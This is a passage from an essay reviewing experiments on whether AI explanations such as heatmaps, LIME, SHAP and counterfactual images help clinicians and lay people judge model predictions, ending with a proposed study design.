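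Heatmaps may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical literature, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

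Another way to protect clinicians from bad predictions is to withhold them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on treatment decisions, again for acute respiratory failure. Clinicians' accuracy was 55 per cent when they saw inaccurate predictions and 62 per cent when the system withheld them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Withholding also led clinicians to miss more patients who needed treatment. This approach requires no explanations, but the system has to identify which of its predictions are likely to be wrong.

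### Accepting errors and rejecting correct answers

The researchers in the *JAMA* trial tampered with the model, but Baer and colleagues describe three experiments in which researchers tampered with the explanations instead. Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with the help of an AI whose explanations were either correct or deliberately wrong. The wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues asked people to identify architectural styles with the help of an AI that gave written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate both while they worked with the AI and afterwards, when they worked alone. Cabitza and colleagues found similar effects with logic puzzles.

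The lasting effect in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment is the most worrying, because it suggests that people had come to believe something false about the subject matter as well as about the AI. A doctor who repeatedly sees a heatmap mark the wrong feature might learn to look for that feature herself.

None of the three experiments used LIME, SHAP or heatmaps. Their explanations were text, with example images added in the bird study. An attentive person could also have caught many of the errors, because the explanation contradicted what was on the screen. When the cause is non-local, there may be no such contradiction to notice. In the sixteen-patch example, every score was correct, but the natural reading of the heatmap was still false. The experiments do show that people can go wrong even when they have the means to check. Heatmaps may also mislead people more than text does. *AI Knows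 Best?* (2025) cites earlier work in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text, although people became more sceptical when the two disagreed.

The mere presence of an explanation can also raise trust. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, which Alqaraawi and colleagues summarise, people judged whether reviews were deceptive while a program highlighted words. The highlighting increased their trust in the program's predictions even when the words were chosen at random.

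*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on decisions, reviewing 68 experiments and other user studies with heatmaps of images. Several studies found that heatmaps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. When the marked areas looked informative, people tended to infer that the AI was right. In one study, medical experts who saw heatmaps diagnosed disease in normal images.

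An explanation is dangerous when the evidence is spread over the image but its largest score happens to fall on a sensible place, such as the lungs. The reader then has a reason to accept the prediction whether or not it is correct.

There is less evidence on whether explanations lead people to reject correct predictions. Müller describes one experiment, by Cau and colleagues, in which heatmaps led people to agree more with predictions about which the AI was unsure and less with those about which it was confident. If the AI's confident predictions were more often correct, this would have led people to accept more wrong predictions and reject more correct ones. Baer and colleagues also cite studies in which nonsensical explanations reduced people's trust. It is plausible that people would also distrust a correct prediction that depends on a property of the whole input, because its heatmap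 may be evenly coloured or look like noise, but those studies didn't test this.

Ideally, people would accept an AI's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones, and so do better than either they or the AI could alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of more than 300 effects, found that on average the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations are meant to help people decide which predictions to trust, so there was room for them to improve the combined performance.

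### Where explanations helped

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared giving people heatmaps with giving them no explanation. Twenty-six reported that heatmaps helped, 14 that they hurt and 33 that they had no effect. These add up to more than 47 because one study can report different results for different tasks or conditions. The counts don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis. But they are enough to show that heatmaps sometimes help.

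How much heatmaps helped depended heavily on the task. They were most consistently useful for finding out that a model relies on something it shouldn't. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they tested it on this task. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them, and people trusted the classifier less after LIME's explanations highlighted the snow. Snow can cover much of a photograph, but it occupies a specific region, and readers recognize it immediately when it is marked.

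Three experiments by Colin and colleagues, which Müller describes, show how narrow the benefit of heatmaps can be. In all three, people predicted the AI's output. Heatmaps helped them detect a bias and learn how the AI told two similar kinds of leaf apart, but didn't help them predict when it would confuse two similar species of fox. Müller suggests that the heatmaps failed there because they looked almost identical for correct and incorrect predictions. As in the example of the pointy and the big nose, people could see which parts of the image mattered to the network but not how it used the features there.

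Müller also found that the benefit depended on whether the AI was right. When people had to judge the AI, heatmaps usually helped more if its prediction was wrong, but when they had to classify the image themselves, heatmaps helped only if it was right. An experiment that includes only one kind of prediction can therefore overstate the benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for instance, found a real benefit but tested only correct advice, so it can't show whether the same explanations would have led people to accept mistakes.

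Other kinds of explanation sometimes do better than heatmaps. Müller's review includes 25 studies that compared heatmaps with extended versions or other explanations, and the heatmaps were inferior in 76 per cent of them. In a study described in the medical review, researchers randomly assigned 118 non-experts to LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or generated counterfactual images. The counterfactual images scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction, though the last two are opinions and don't show that people understood the explanations.

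Radiologists have also predicted an AI's behavior fairly well from examples. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) used a technique called Bayesian Teaching, which chooses examples that should help a learner infer how a model behaves. Radiologists predicted whether an AI would detect a collapsed lung, and were right on six of eight trials on average. Their predictions followed the AI's classifications even after the analysis controlled for their own diagnoses. The result is encouraging but imprecise, because each radiologist completed only eight trials.

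People can also follow an additive model when they can see all of it. Alqaraawi and colleagues mention experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which 1,250 people estimated a linear model's output better when it had two features instead of eight and they could see the weights. The toy bank is a model of this kind. The result gives little reason to expect people to do as well with a list of scores for a complex model.

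The anchors paper by Ribeiro and colleagues provides some direct evidence about rules. It reported that people who saw these rules, called anchors, predicted the model's output on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations or none. This advantage is likely to shrink when a prediction depends on the whole input, because the rule then becomes too long to be useful.

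### The comparison these experiments lack

Much of this evidence isn't about the methods in the earlier sections. In Müller's review, 57 per cent of the studies used Grad-CAM and only 10 per cent, or seven studies, used LIME. The main experiments also differ in the kind of cause behind the predictions:

| Experiment | Explanation | Cause of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Baer and colleagues | simulated heatmaps | one stretch of a curve |
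| Alqaraawi and colleagues | heatmaps from network internals | unknown |
| *JAMA* trial | heatmaps from network internals (Grad-CAM) | age, body-mass index or a filter |
| 35 neurosurgeons | gradient heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | unknown |
| 118 non-experts | LIME, heatmaps from network internals, counterfactual images | unknown |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, wolves and huskies | LIME | snow in the background |
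| Morrison and colleagues, Spitzer and colleagues | text, and example images for the birds | not varied |

SHAP isn't in the table because Lundberg and Lee's user study didn't test predictions or decisions. The theorems and benchmarks give good reasons to expect mistakes when people use SHAP scores for either purpose, but they don't measure how often people make them.

None of these experiments gave people the same task with a local cause in one group and a non-local cause in another. The closest is probably a study by Adebayo and colleagues (2022), which Müller describes. Heatmaps helped people judge a model more realistically when it relied on a spurious correlation, but not when its training labels were wrong, some of its learned weights had been reset, or the images were unlike those it had been trained on. In those three cases, people tended to ignore the heatmaps and go by the predicted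 labels. These faults have no particular location in an image, which fits the idea that heatmaps help only with things that do. But the study compared different kinds of fault rather than different kinds of cause for the same prediction, and a spurious correlation need not be local.

Without that comparison, these results don't show how many of people's errors come from non-local causes. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people often failed even when the cause was local and the heatmaps were perfect. Clinicians may miss a filter because no region contains it, because they have never learned to read heatmaps, or because they trust the model too much, and each problem would call for a different remedy.

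Baer and colleagues' design could separate these reasons with a few changes. One group would see curves whose class depends on a single peak or valley, and another would see curves whose class depends on the average level or the dominant frequency. The researchers would first check that people learn both rules equally easily when told them outright. Within each group, some people would get LIME or SHAP scores for time steps, some a score for the property that determines the class, and some no explanation. If time-step scores helped only the first group but property scores helped both, the problem would be dividing the input into time steps. If neither kind of score helped either group, scoring properties instead of time steps wouldn't be enough.
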